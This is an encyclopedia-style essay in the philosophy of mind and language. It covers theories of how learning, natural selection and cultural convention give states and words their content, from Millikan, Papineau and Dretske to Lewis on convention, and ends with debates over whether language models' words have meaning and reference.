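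Her simplest example is a pair of identical twins, a violinist and a clarinettist. The violinist has calluses on the fingertips of the left hand, and the clarinettist has one on the right thumb. The twins have the same genes and the same history of selection, but the violinist's calluses are there to protect the fingertips and the clarinettist's is there to protect the thumb. One can also say that every callus has the same function, to protect the skin under it.

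The twins also help answer an objection Devitt makes to Papineau. Devitt finds it plausible that belief-forming mechanisms have functions, but much less plausible that each particular belief has one, just as hair may have a function although no single hair does. But beliefs are more like calluses than hairs if each one forms in response to a particular condition and serves to deal with it. Millikan can give this reply more easily than Papineau, who needs selection to have favoured each type of belief, or at least the concepts in it.

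Millikan thought that some proper functions do not go back to genes alone. In *The Language-Thought Partnership*, she describes the opposite reading of her view as a misunderstanding, caused partly by her habit of calling proper functions "biological". Copied words and customs can have direct functions, so some of the history behind a person's concept may be cultural.

### How specific the derived content is

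Garson objects that derived functions allow only small variations on what evolved. For example, a bee can dance at a new angle, but no angle could mean communism. Roloff replies that this is a limitation of bees, and that human concept formation may depend on a much more flexible relation, so that nearly anything can be the adaptor. This answers the objection as Garson states it, but a relation this flexible may not determine exactly what the concept is about.

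In Millikan's example, young sea otters learn from their mothers what to eat. Their learning mechanism has the relational function of producing a disposition to eat whatever the mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, the pup acquires a state with the derived function of making it collect and eat sea urchins. But a mother eating sea urchins is also eating spiny things and small animals from the seabed. Selection determined that the chameleon's match should be in colour, but for the otter one must still say in what respect the pup's food should be the same as its mother's.

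Millikan can exclude some of the alternatives. She requires the producer to have a systematic way of varying its representations with the conditions they represent. The child has no way of forming one belief about toffee made on a Tuesday and another about toffee made on a Wednesday, so her concept is not about toffee made on a Tuesday. The concept's function may also help. If that function is to store information for later use, *toffee* is a better candidate than *thing in a gold wrapper*, because what she learns about the taste won't apply to a gold-wrapped chocolate coin. But she could also store useful information about sweets in general, or about this brand of toffee, and neither consideration decides between these candidates and *toffee*.

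Christopher Peacocke raised a different problem about precision. Someone may believe that all stars have a certain property, including stars so distant that they can never affect us. Peacocke asked why the content isn't just that all the stars that can affect us have the property, since the truth of this weaker claim would seem to be enough for the belief to be useful. Millikan answers that content comes from a rule that covers past successes in general, not from what would be enough in one case. Most of our beliefs about "all" of something concern small groups in which every member can matter, such as the belief that all the cookies are gone or that all the family's bicycles are in use. If such cases explain why we have the mechanisms for forming beliefs of this kind, the same rule gives a belief about all stars its full content. This is a good answer to Peacocke, but it assumes that the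 believer already has a concept of stars, so it doesn't help to explain how a new concept gets its content.

Papineau's account has its own problem with precision, because what rewarded the child was also sugary and in a gold wrapper. Devitt points out that what a desire brings about can be described in many ways, and that a history of reward doesn't seem to determine which description gives the desire its content.

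### Whether learning makes copies

Hearts descend from earlier hearts, but it is less clear what descends from what when a child learns to look in a drawer. Each occurrence of R may be a copy of the one before, but it may be more accurate to say that one lasting connection in her brain causes them all and grows stronger without copying itself. Kingsbury argues that most human beliefs do not come from a process of copying and selection.

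If nothing is copied, a learned state can't have a direct function under Millikan's clause (1), but it can still have a derived one. Papineau's 1993 definition leaves open whether copying is needed, since it requires only that "some selection process" favoured items with a certain effect. He and Garson later argued that copying isn't needed, because a neural connection can acquire a function by lasting longer than its competitors.

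## Dretske's account of indicators recruited by reward (1988 onwards)

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* is about how the content of people's thoughts can help explain what they do. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) introduce the problem with Dretske's example. Fred walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes that there is a beer in the fridge. But his legs move because nerve signals make his muscles contract, and a neuroscientist could in principle trace those signals without mentioning beer. Dretske wanted to show that the content of Fred's belief still helps explain why he goes to the kitchen. He therefore needed two theories, one of how an inner state gets its content and one of how that content helps explain behaviour. Only the first is needed to show that learning can fix content, and an objection to the second may not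 affect it.

### Three types of representational system

Dretske kept his earlier theory's strict standard for indication. As Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, a state C indicates a condition F only if the probability of F, given C and certain background conditions, is 1. The background conditions need to hold only locally. For example, a ringing doorbell in Dretske's neighbourhood indicates that someone is at the door, but it would not in a place where animals often pressed the button (discussed in Stich 1990, *Building Belief*).

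An indicator in this sense can't be wrong, so error again has to come from functions. Dretske sorted representational systems by where their functions come from, and *The Nature of Consciousness* lists his three types:

- Type I systems consist of symbols, such as the marks on a map. The marks have no power of their own to indicate anything, and people give them their function.
- Type II systems include gauges. The needle of a fuel gauge really does indicate how much fuel is in the tank, but it also indicates the current in the wire behind it. People decide that its job is to indicate the fuel.
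- Type III systems are natural. Their elements indicate things, and their functions do not come from people either.

Only a Type III system could explain content without relying on somebody else's thoughts. Dretske therefore proposed a natural process, learning by reward, that could give a brain state the function of indicating something, as a designer does for the needle.

### Triggering and structuring causes

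When a rat presses a lever, its paw moves. The paw also moves if an experimenter lifts it, but then the rat hasn't done anything. Dretske concluded that behaviour is the process of a state inside the animal (C) causing a movement (M), not just the movement itself.

Such a process can have both a *triggering cause*, which sets it going, and a *structuring cause*, which explains why the trigger has that effect. Lockery and Stich imagine a house where the garage door opens on a warm afternoon. The heat has bent a metal strip in the thermostat, which has closed a circuit and started the motor. This explains why the door opened when it did, but not why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or perhaps somebody wired it that way as a joke. We couldn't learn which from a description of the circuit, however detailed.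 Dretske's later example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

Dretske held that reasons are structuring causes. A neuroscientist who traces the signals to Fred's legs finds the triggering causes. The content of Fred's belief is supposed to explain why the state that set off those signals came to have this effect on his legs. If so, the two explanations do not compete, because they explain different things.

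### The bird and the red pellets

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Suppose that the bird lives in an aviary where the red pellets taste good and the grey ones taste foul. Dretske's account then goes like this:

1. The bird's visual system enters a certain state, C, when a red pellet is in view. C indicates red pellets, but at first it has no special effect on what the bird does.
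2. While exploring, the bird pecks at various things, including some red pellets, which it finds good to eat. This reward depends both on there being a red pellet and on the bird's pecking at it.
3. The reward strengthens the connection between C and the pecking movement, M. It doesn't strengthen the connection between M and the state that indicates grey pellets.
4. C now causes M, and part of the reason is that C indicated red pellets.
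5. C has thereby acquired the function of indicating red pellets. It represents that there is a red pellet, and Dretske counts it as a simple kind of belief.

Dretske called this process *recruitment*. In general terms:

C indicates F.

C comes to cause M because C indicates F.

So C acquires the function of indicating F, and represents F.

C gained control over pecking because the reward depended on the condition that C indicated. If the grey pellets had tasted just as good, the bird might still have learned to peck at pellets, but C would have had no advantage over the state that indicates grey ones.

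Dretske treats desire as the other half of the process. According to Ludwig, Dretske identifies a basic desire for a reward with the animal's tendency to form such connections when the reward follows. On this view, the bird wants food to the extent that getting food strengthens whatever connection led to it.

A month later, someone drops a red glass bead into the aviary. The bead causes C, and the bird pecks at it. C still has the function of indicating red pellets, so the bird has misrepresented the bead as a red pellet.

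The case resembles that of the girl who mistook a chaffinch for a robin in fog, but Dretske now has a better answer to Fodor's objection about what would have happened during the lessons. A bead would also have produced C while the bird was learning, but none did, and none ever rewarded the bird, so beads don't help explain why C causes pecking. Dretske can appeal to what actually built the connection, whereas his earlier theory had to consider what would have activated the state. He also no longer needs an exact end to the learning period, because C can misrepresent as soon as it has some control over pecking for the right reason, even if later rewards strengthen the connection further. The account so far leaves open whether C is about red pellets, red things or food, since all of these were present when the bird was rewarded.

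### Learned reasons and evolved responses

The frog's fibres also have a function, which comes from natural selection. Dretske accepted that evolved states like these can represent things, but denied that their content gives the animal a reason for what it does.

An individual frog's fibres make its tongue snap because it inherited genes for that wiring. It would have had the same wiring if it had grown up in a laboratory without flies, where only specks of dirt set the fibres off. So what this frog's fibres indicate does not explain why they make it snap. By contrast, C would not have come to cause the bird's pecking if C had not indicated red pellets in the bird's own life. Dretske concluded that what an individual's state indicates explains that individual's behaviour only when the behaviour is learned, and therefore that only learned representations can act as reasons.

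One possible objection to Dretske is that the fibres of the frog's ancestors did indicate flies, and that this is why the frog has the genes. An example of Elliott Sober's supports Dretske. If a school admits only children who can read, the rule explains why everyone in the class can read, but it doesn't explain why Sam can, because he learned from his parents. In the same way, selection may explain why the pond is full of frogs with this wiring without explaining why this frog has it. Neander disputed Sober's conclusion, arguing that complex traits evolve in many steps and that selection at one step affects which variations can arise at the next. Past selection may therefore help explain how any particular frog came to have its wiring. If Neander is right, the contrast between the frog and the bird is less sharp than Dretske thought, although the fibres that indicated flies still belonged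 to other frogs.

The difference Dretske describes is in what content can explain, not in the standard of correctness. The frog that snaps at a passing bit of dirt has made an error, just as the bird has with the bead.

According to Butlin, Dennett (1991) objected in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* that it is unclear why learning has to establish the relation between the world, the inner state and the behaviour, when evolution or design could do so too. A second bird might hatch with the connection between C and pecking already in place, because its ancestors lived on red pellets. It would peck at the same things as the first bird and make the same mistakes about beads. It seems arbitrary to say that only the first bird pecks for a reason.

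One reply is that, without a requirement of learning, too many things would act for reasons. A thermostat has an inner state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discussed, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, presumably because some inner state tracks the season. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and it does seem too weak. It shows that some further requirement is needed, but not that the requirement has to be learning, because requiring flexible behaviour, for example, might also exclude the plant and the thermostat.

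Butlin suggests that one could say more by appealing to *autonomy*, in the sense used in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. A system is autonomous to the extent that it does not depend on the information that went into its initial form. The first bird had to learn that red pellets are worth eating, while the second hatched with that information. This is a real difference, but it may not be the one Dretske needs. Suppose the second bird could also learn to stop pecking if the red pellets became foul. It would then seem fairly autonomous even before it had learned anything. So autonomy gives us a reason to think that agents must be able to learn, but not that they must have learned every representation they act on. Butlin grants that the learning requirement needs more justification.

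Dretske's best reply is still that nothing in the second bird's own life explains why C makes it peck. But this reply works only if a reason must be a structuring cause that operated in the individual's own lifetime, which Dennett questions. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* also defends the view that sensory states with a single fixed response can help explain behavior as representations. Dennett's objection seems to succeed against the claim that only learned representations can be reasons, but it does not undermine the claim that learning can give a state content.

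### Objections to the theory of content

In Dretske's theory, a correlation supplies the candidates for content, and a function is supposed to select one of them. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that this combination fails to produce representation, but he thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory.

A simple calculation shows why the two parts fit together badly. Let *g* be what the bird gains by pecking at a red pellet, and let *c* be what it loses by pecking at anything else. Pecking whenever C occurs is worthwhile, on average, if

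P(F | C) · *g* > (1 − P(F | C)) · *c*

which is the same as

P(F | C) > *c* / (*g* + *c*)

If a pellet benefits a bird nine times as much as a wasted peck harms it, pecking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a pellet is above one in ten. Reward could therefore recruit a state that usually occurs without a pellet. Such a state never indicated pellets in Dretske's sense, which requires the probability of a pellet given the state to be 1, so the bird can't have learned to peck because the state indicated them. But it would be natural to say that the state represents pellets and is often wrong, much as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs although nearly all of them fail.

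The strict definition also makes error depend on how common lookalikes were during learning. If beads had been among the pellets from the start, C would have indicated only *red pellet or bead*, and the bird could not have been wrong about a bead. If beads had been very rare, it is hard to say what C would have indicated. Stich makes the same point about birds that learn to avoid foul-tasting butterflies in places with varying numbers of harmless lookalikes, and he finds no principled cutoff between common and rare.

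Dretske could relax the definition and require only that C make F more probable, which the calculation suggests is enough for recruitment. But C's content would then depend less on the correlation and more on the reward, which would bring the theory close to Papineau's. This drawback seems acceptable, since learning would still give C its function.

Dretske never defines "function", and Valerie Hardcastle argued that the notion he relies on doesn't fit the data from operant conditioning experiments. She did not consider this a deep flaw, because she thought the changes known to occur in the brain during learning could provide a better notion.

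Lockery and Stich had found that some of these changes matched Dretske's account quite well. Their main evidence comes from *Aplysia*, a marine mollusc that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. A shock to the tail produces a much stronger withdrawal. In experiments published in 1983, researchers paired the activity of one sensory neuron from the siphon with a shock to the tail. The gill's response to that neuron grew stronger, but its response to a second, unpaired neuron did not. Later work located the change at the synapse between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. Each sensory neuron indicates a touch on a particular part of the siphon, so it can stand for C, and the motor neuron's effect on the gill can stand for M.

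In *Aplysia* the connection already existed and only became stronger, whereas Dretske's examples may suggest that learning creates a new one. Lockery and Stich reply that this doesn't matter, because Dretske needs to explain only why reward favoured this indicator over others. A more serious limitation is that the shock came whatever the animal did, so this was *classical conditioning*, in which an animal learns that one event goes with another. Hardcastle's objection was about operant conditioning, and researchers then knew much less about how that works in the brain. The *Aplysia* results therefore support the idea that the nervous system can selectively strengthen one indicator's connection, but they do not answer Hardcastle's objection.

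The theory also has trouble explaining some human thoughts. Lockery and Stich point out that Fred can believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without having any idea how to tell a diamond from a fake. Nothing in his head indicates diamonds, so reward can't have recruited an indicator of them. Protons raise a slightly different problem. Since they are everywhere, C never occurs without them, and it indicates them in the strict sense. But no reward ever depended on whether protons were there, so C can't have come to control behaviour because it indicated them. The theory therefore correctly implies that the bird's state is not about protons, but it doesn't explain how anyone's state could be. It does better with a child's belief about a new sweet, which the child can see, taste and learn to look for. Dretske thought that an adult's beliefs differ from a rat's mainly in belonging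 to a much richer network. Perhaps such a network can explain thoughts about diamonds and protons, but recruitment alone does not.

### Objections to the theory of mental causation

Ludwig's first structural objection is that a belief has no characteristic effect on behaviour, whereas reward in Dretske's schema connects C to one kind of movement, M. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may return the insult, hit you, quietly plan your embarrassment or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. If C later causes a different movement, how it came to cause M doesn't explain this. Dretske could say that reward recruits C for a more general role, in which its effects depend on the animal's other states. Ludwig doubts that reward could do this, because the animal's reward system responds only to what reaches its senses, not to the distant conditions that its states indicate.

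This objection is also a problem for the theory of content. If most human beliefs never controlled a movement of their own, they don't fit the schema, so the theory gives them no content. Papineau's version has less difficulty with such beliefs, because it doesn't tie a belief to any one kind of action.

Ludwig calls his second objection deeper. C acquires its function only when it has come to cause M because it indicated F. By then C already causes M, so its having the function can't be what made it do so. What did so was the earlier fact that C indicated F. Ludwig also puts the point more formally. Let B stand for "C causes some movement" and D for "C indicated F". On Dretske's account, to say that C represents F is to say that B because D. If C's representing F explains why C causes M, it must also explain why C causes some movement, since M is a movement. So we get:

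B because (B because D)

Ludwig argues that this makes no sense. If the part in brackets is true, then D explains B, and the fact that D explains B does not explain B.

Dretske could avoid the problem by saying that C represents F whenever C indicated F in the past, but then almost everything would be a representation, because almost everything that has lasted for any time has indicated something. According to Ludwig, Dretske has to choose between content that can't explain behaviour and content that almost everything has.

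When Ludwig presented an earlier version of the paper in 1991, Dretske replied that content is relevant to explanation because it points to the real causes. Ludwig finds this implausible and asks why we shouldn't just cite the past indication. But explanations of this sort are quite common. We might say that a man's skin is red because he is sunburnt. To be sunburnt is, roughly, to have skin that the sun has made red, so the sun reddened his skin, not his being sunburnt. The explanation is still informative, because we learn from it that he doesn't have a rash. Content could be informative in the same way. Ludwig is still right that this is less than Dretske promised, since Dretske had set out to show that reasons are causes.

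Ludwig adds that the distinction between triggering and structuring causes doesn't remove the competition from neuroscience, because a neuroscientist can also describe how the connection between C and M formed. This is true, but the description would be incomplete if it covered only what happened inside the bird. Lockery and Stich, who are otherwise critical of Dretske, observe that if only one of two identical twin rats responds to the light by pressing the lever, even a complete account of the circuitry wouldn't fully explain the difference. We also have to know what happened to each rat, and in what environment.

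Lynne Rudder Baker charged the theory with circularity. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, accepts the charge but argues that a modified version of the theory escapes it. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), other critics complained that Dretske explains why states of one type cause movements of another type, but not how the content of a belief makes a difference on a particular occasion, such as when someone gets up. The article proposes extending Dretske's account to single actions to show how content can play a part in each of them.

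Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, press the question of what the structuring causes really are. They argue in three steps:

1. If facts about meaning are structuring causes, Dretske has to distinguish meanings far more finely than anyone ordinarily would.
2. Even these finely divided facts are not the structuring causes, because facts about information are better candidates. It was C's carrying information about red pellets, and not its having the function of doing so, that led to the connection with pecking.
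3. Facts about information are not the structuring causes either. The real causes are facts of *co-instantiation*, which means that C and F actually occurred together.

The second step is close to Ludwig's objection and undermines Dretske's account in the same way. The third step goes further, as an example with two birds shows. In the first bird, C reliably indicates red pellets, but in the second it does not. The second bird's C could easily have occurred without a red pellet, but by luck the two occurred together all thirty times the bird pecked. Both birds got the same thirty rewards, so both now have the same connection. Reliable indication affected the learning only by making it likely that C and the pellets would occur together.

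If Hofmann and Schulte are right about this, their objection also undermines the theory of content, at least as Dretske stated it. He held that C acquires the function of indicating F by coming to cause M because it indicated F, but on their view nothing ever comes to cause a movement for that reason. The theory of content is easier to repair than the theory of mental causation, though. One could say that C acquires the function of occurring when there is a red pellet because reward strengthened its connection to pecking when C and a red pellet occurred together. The bird's own learning would still explain why it is wrong about the bead.

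## Words and conventions as products of cultural selection (1969 onwards)

A child who learns the word "toffee" doesn't have to discover its use by trial and error, because other people settled that before she was born. She can use the word wrongly, so it has a standard of correctness, but neither her genes nor her own rewards set that standard. Convention is the obvious explanation, but philosophers disagree about what a convention is, and it involves selection only on some accounts.

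### Lewis on mutual expectation

The American philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis in *Convention* (1969). He started from *coordination problems*, in which people do well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination would work. Suppose that a customer wants toffee and could ask for it by saying either "toffee" or "gub". If the sale goes through, she and the shopkeeper each gain 1:

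| | Shopkeeper gives toffee for "toffee" | Shopkeeper gives toffee for "gub" |
|---|---|---|
| Customer says "toffee" | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Customer says "gub" | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Either matching pair is an equilibrium, since neither person could do better by changing alone. Nothing about the sounds favours one pair over the other. Lewis held that people settle such problems through their expectations of each other, which often come from precedent. They need no explicit agreement, and they could hardly have made one about their first words without already having a language.

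The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition in five clauses. A regularity R in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if:

1. Everyone conforms to R. In the child's town, people who want toffee say "toffee", and shopkeepers who hear it reach for the toffee.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Here, they all want the sale to go through.
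4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform to R, provided that at least all but one do. If the rest of the town says "toffee", nobody wants a lone customer to say "gub".
5. There is another regularity, incompatible with R, that everyone would prefer on the same condition. If the town had said "gub", they would all have wanted to keep to that.

All this must also be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final version allows for occasional exceptions.

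Most talk doesn't call for any particular action. If the child's mother says that there is toffee in the drawer, the natural response is to believe her, and people don't choose their beliefs by preference. In 1975 Lewis therefore replaced the fourth clause with the requirement that expecting others to conform gives each person a good reason to conform, and that reason can be a reason for belief. He defined a language L as a function that assigns to each sentence the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A population uses L if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in L, meaning that speakers try not to say what is false in L and hearers believe what they are told.

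Critics replied that a liar has no reason to be truthful just because other people are. Tyler Burge objected with a different example, an isolated people who believe for religious reasons that theirs is the only possible language. Their words are surely conventional, but they don't know of any alternative.

The larger difficulty for a theory of content is that Lewis explains the meanings of words in terms of beliefs, preferences and expectations, which already have content. His theory therefore can't help to explain how thoughts get their content. This is no objection to it as a theory of language, since Lewis meant to explain language in terms of thought.

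### Millikan on copying and precedent

Millikan's account of conventions, which she began in her 1984 book and developed in *Language: A Biological Model* (2005), doesn't require anyone to expect anything. In *Language conventions made simple*, she describes conventions as patterns that people reproduce and that spread partly through weight of precedent rather than because they work better than the alternatives. A pattern is reproduced if the later instances would have differed correspondingly had the earlier ones been different. Children learn from their parents to loosen a stuck jar lid in hot water, but this isn't a convention, because hot water works whatever anyone did before.

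People can follow a convention without knowing it. Millikan (2021), in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, gives the example of how far apart people stand when they talk. The distance varies between cultures, and if you stand too close, the other person moves. You gradually learn to keep the usual distance, much as you learn any other skill.

Some conventions do nothing useful, but words generally survive because of their effects. A word's *stabilizing function* is the effect that encourages speakers to keep using it and hearers to keep responding to it in the same way. For "toffee", the account goes roughly like this:

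1. In the past, people said things like "pass the toffee" and "there's toffee in the drawer".
2. Often enough, hearers responded by passing the toffee or looking for it in the drawer.
3. Speakers got what they wanted often enough to keep using the word. Hearers found toffee, or at least pleased the speaker, often enough to keep responding.
4. Children picked up both the use and the response.
5. So part of the reason people say "toffee" today is that the word has directed hearers to toffee.

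As Millikan points out, "Hello!" has a function of this kind but is neither true nor false. Sentences that do have content get it in the same way as the honeybee dance. "There's toffee in the drawer" normally leads a hearer to toffee only if there is toffee in the drawer, so the sentence is false if the child's brother has eaten the toffee. Strictly, only the whole sentence has a truth condition, and "toffee" has meaning through what it regularly contributes to such sentences.

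Attending to what people copy also helps with a problem for Lewis. An absurdly long sentence has a meaning, but a convention of trust can't determine it, because hearers would suspect a joke or a bet and wouldn't trust the speaker. Millikan (1995), in *Pushme pullyu Representations*, observes that speakers usually reproduce words and syntactic forms rather than whole sentences. The parts of a new sentence can therefore have a history of selection even if the sentence doesn't. Someone still has to explain how the histories of the parts determine what they mean in combination.

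Like the bird's pecking at red pellets, the use of a word doesn't have to succeed every time. Millikan compares it to a child's pestering for things, which continues because it occasionally works. But using a word has to be worthwhile for both speakers and hearers, whereas pecking only had to benefit the bird.

### What differs from individual learning

Words are clearly copied, whereas it is unclear whether a rat copies anything when it learns to press a lever. A child says "toffee" because her mother does, and would say "gub" if her mother did. Words can therefore have direct proper functions. Learning is still the mechanism, since speakers collectively learn how to speak and hearers learn how to respond.

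Words also avoid the problem that Papineau's account has with a belief's first occurrence. "Toffee" has its function the first time the child says it, because that function comes from other people's successes with the word. Only the first person ever to use the sound for toffee had no such history.

Another difference is that food rewards only the rat, whereas a word's stabilizing function has to serve both speakers and hearers. *Conventions and belief-desire psychology* objects that Millikan underestimates the gap between their interests. The objection has some force, since a customer can understand a salesman perfectly without believing him, and perhaps words stay in use because hearers understand them, whether or not they believe what they hear. Origgi and Sperber (2000), in *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language*, use Millikan's framework but reject her view of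 language, drawing on the psychology of how people work out what others have in mind. One could accept their general approach and still say that the selected function of "toffee" is to give hearers evidence that the speaker is thinking of toffee. But that would make the word's content depend on the content of thoughts, which Millikan wanted to avoid.

A word's function can also conflict with the purpose of the person using it. In Millikan's example, someone says "Open the door" only because she has put a booby trap above it. Past use gives the imperative form the function of getting the hearer to open the door. Her intention to set off the trap gives her utterance a second, derived function. Opening the door serves both functions, but if she is acting in a play and wants the door to stay shut, they conflict. The rat's habit has no comparable second function, since only the rat's own history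 contributes to it.

Cultural selection may also make content more precise. The child's rewards may not distinguish *toffee* from *sweet in a gold wrapper*, but other speakers have used the word for toffee in tins, in silver paper and in the pan, and hearers have responded successfully. This wider use excludes more candidate contents than one child's experience could. It doesn't distinguish between contents that fit every use equally well, such as *toffee* and *whatever chemical structure all toffee has*.

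### Cultural selection of ways of thinking

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued that culture passes on some of the mechanisms people think with, as well as the thoughts themselves. She used reading as her model case. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so natural selection has had little time to produce a mechanism for reading. Yet literate adults have an area of visual cortex that responds selectively to written words because they were taught to read. Heyes argued that imitation, language and *mindreading*, the ability to work out what other people think and want, also come from cultural evolution. On her view, our genes supply a more sociable temperament than other apes have, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general-purpose learning.

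Heyes's argument is easiest to test on imitation. To copy a facial expression, a baby has to connect the sight of someone else's face with a movement of its own face, which it can't see. Heyes thinks babies learn this connection because adults imitate them, and because mirrors and shared games let them see and make a movement at the same time. An influential 1977 study had reported that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues. But Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 babies repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found no reliable imitation of any gesture they tried. This supports Heyes, but not decisively, because a trait can appear late and still be largely genetic, as adult teeth do.

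If Heyes is right, the first step of Millikan's account of learned beliefs would need to change, because some of the mechanisms that produce beliefs would get their functions from cultural selection. The content of a child's thought that her brother wants toffee could then depend on the cultural history of mindreading. Heyes would have to show both that children learn mindreading from other people and that some ways of doing it spread because they worked better. There is less evidence for the second claim.

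The anthropologist Dan Sperber has argued that most cultural transmission isn't copying. Someone who starts laughing because others are laughing produces a similar sound, but its form comes from the person's own body. Similarly, people who retell a story may keep turning it into the same kind of story because human minds are alike. If that is why the story has its present form, its past effects don't explain the form, so they don't give it a function. This matters less for words than for ways of thinking. Nothing in human nature would lead a child to the sound "toffee" unless she had heard it, but she can't observe ways of thinking and has to reconstruct them from what people say and do.

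Even real copying makes errors. If each step preserves a feature with a probability of 0.95, the chance that it survives twenty steps unchanged is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. But selection can compensate. Suppose people copy one variant *w* times as often as its rivals, and that a proportion *q* of the copies are accurate. If the errors never recreate the variant, it can persist as long as

*w* · *q* > 1

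Poor copying weakens cultural selection but does not make it impossible. A variant that people copy twice as often as its rivals, for example, can survive when 40 per cent of the copies are wrong.

### Iterated learning in the laboratory

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested what repeated copying does to a language. They started with random strings of syllables as names for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three movements. Each participant studied 14 of the pictures with their names and then named all 27. The researchers used these answers to teach the next participant. Each of the two experiments had four chains of ten people.

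In the first experiment, the languages became much easier to learn, and later participants often gave the "right" name to pictures they had never studied. But most of the words disappeared. In one chain, *tuge* came to name everything that moved horizontally. In the second experiment, if several pictures had the same name, the researchers showed the next person only one of them. The languages again became easier to learn, but they kept many more distinct words, which had developed meaningful parts. In one chain, the beginning of a word indicated the colour, and the endings *-ki*, *-plo* and *-pilu* indicated horizontal, bouncing and spiralling movement.

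No participant designed this system, since they were only trying to reproduce the names they had learned. The structure arose because each lesson left out about half the pictures. If the pictures are chosen at random each time, the chance that a given picture appears in all ten lessons is (14/27)¹⁰, or about one in 700. A name unrelated to the others is therefore almost certain to be lost at some point, but one that fits a pattern can survive because someone who hasn't seen it can reconstruct it.

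The experiment is good evidence that cultural transmission can produce structure that looks designed, but it provides less evidence about content. The chains favoured languages that were easy to learn, which explains why words came to have reusable endings but not why *-ki* was about horizontal movement. The ending had that content because the experimenters had paired names with pictures and asked participants to name pictures. It also did not count as a failure that *tuge* covered many different pictures, because nobody had to use the word to tell another person which picture was meant.

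Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues added hearers in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015). They had pairs of people use an artificial language to pick out pictures for each other. Languages passed from pair to pair became structured and could still distinguish the pictures, but languages that stayed with one pair did not become structured. This is closer to Millikan's account, because hearers' responses now helped determine which words survived. But the participants could already think about shapes and movements, so the experiment still doesn't show selection producing content without any existing content to draw on.

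### Language models as users of an existing language

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in very large amounts of text. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that such a model has mental states with content, but argues that its outputs can be meaningful even without them. An ant whose track in the sand happens to spell out a sentence hasn't used the sentence meaningfully. Grindrod argues that a model, unlike the ant, can rely on an existing language, as ordinary speakers do when they use words whose meanings they didn't create.

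One version of the argument draws on Gareth Evans, who held that each name belongs to a *naming practice*, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. *Producers* add to this information through their own dealings with the thing, while *consumers* only get it from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that a language model is also a consumer, because it has stored the information associated with a name and can use it flexibly. It isn't a producer, because it has encountered things only through text. This reason applies less clearly to models that also take in photographs.

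The second version uses Millikan's theory, on which a word's meaning on a given occasion comes from its lineage and doesn't require any accompanying mental state. People used "toffee" where they did partly because of what the word does for speakers and hearers. A model trained on their text has become sensitive to these factors, so the word's stabilizing function helps explain why the model produces it. Grindrod contrasts this with a much simpler program that chooses each word based only on the word before it, which probably captures too little about why people used the word.

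Millikan's theory probably doesn't support this contrast. If people had said "gub" instead of "toffee", the simple program would have produced "gub" too, so its words are also reproductions by her definition, as are a parrot's. The lineage argument therefore shows that the words in a model's output, unlike the ant's track, have their public meanings. Grindrod wants the stronger conclusion that the model uses the words meaningfully, as a speaker does. The appeal to stored information seems a more promising way to support that conclusion.

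Evans's distinction might also help with Fred, who believes that his wife's stone is a diamond but can't tell diamonds from fakes. Jewellers can, and they keep the word "diamond" connected to diamonds, so Fred can use it to talk about them. Physicists may do the same for "proton". This explains Fred's *thoughts* only if a thought can take its content from a public word, which Lewis's order of explanation doesn't allow.

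### Disputes over communication chains

Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a name refers through a chain of communication. Somebody names a baby Aristotle, others pick up the name from them, and the chain eventually reaches speakers who know almost nothing about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that language models can belong to such chains, because the words they learn from have histories of referring to things. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied the same year that their argument works at most for a narrow class of expressions, such as names.

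Names raise a further difficulty, because Kripke required each speaker to intend to refer to the same thing as the person they got the name from. Without this condition, if Joan called her cat Aristotle, the chain would lead back to the philosopher, and she would be talking about him whenever she called the cat. If the condition is right, a model needs intentions to join the chain, so appealing to an existing language doesn't avoid the question of mental content.

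Evans used the name "Madagascar" as a counterexample to Kripke's account. It apparently once named part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island while meaning to use it as others did. It now names the island, although speakers intended to preserve the reference. A selectionist can explain this change quite well. For centuries, the name has stayed in use because it directs people to the island. Grindrod notes that Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which of several things a shared name refers to. Grindrod suggests that later conversation might settle this instead.

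Ordinary words raise the same problem. *Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?* points out that a form such as "clear" belongs to several lineages, so people copy the use of the form in a context rather than the form alone. A modern language model processes an ambiguous word differently depending on the words around it. This processing helps determine which use of the word is involved, as a speaker's intention would, whether or not the model has intentions.

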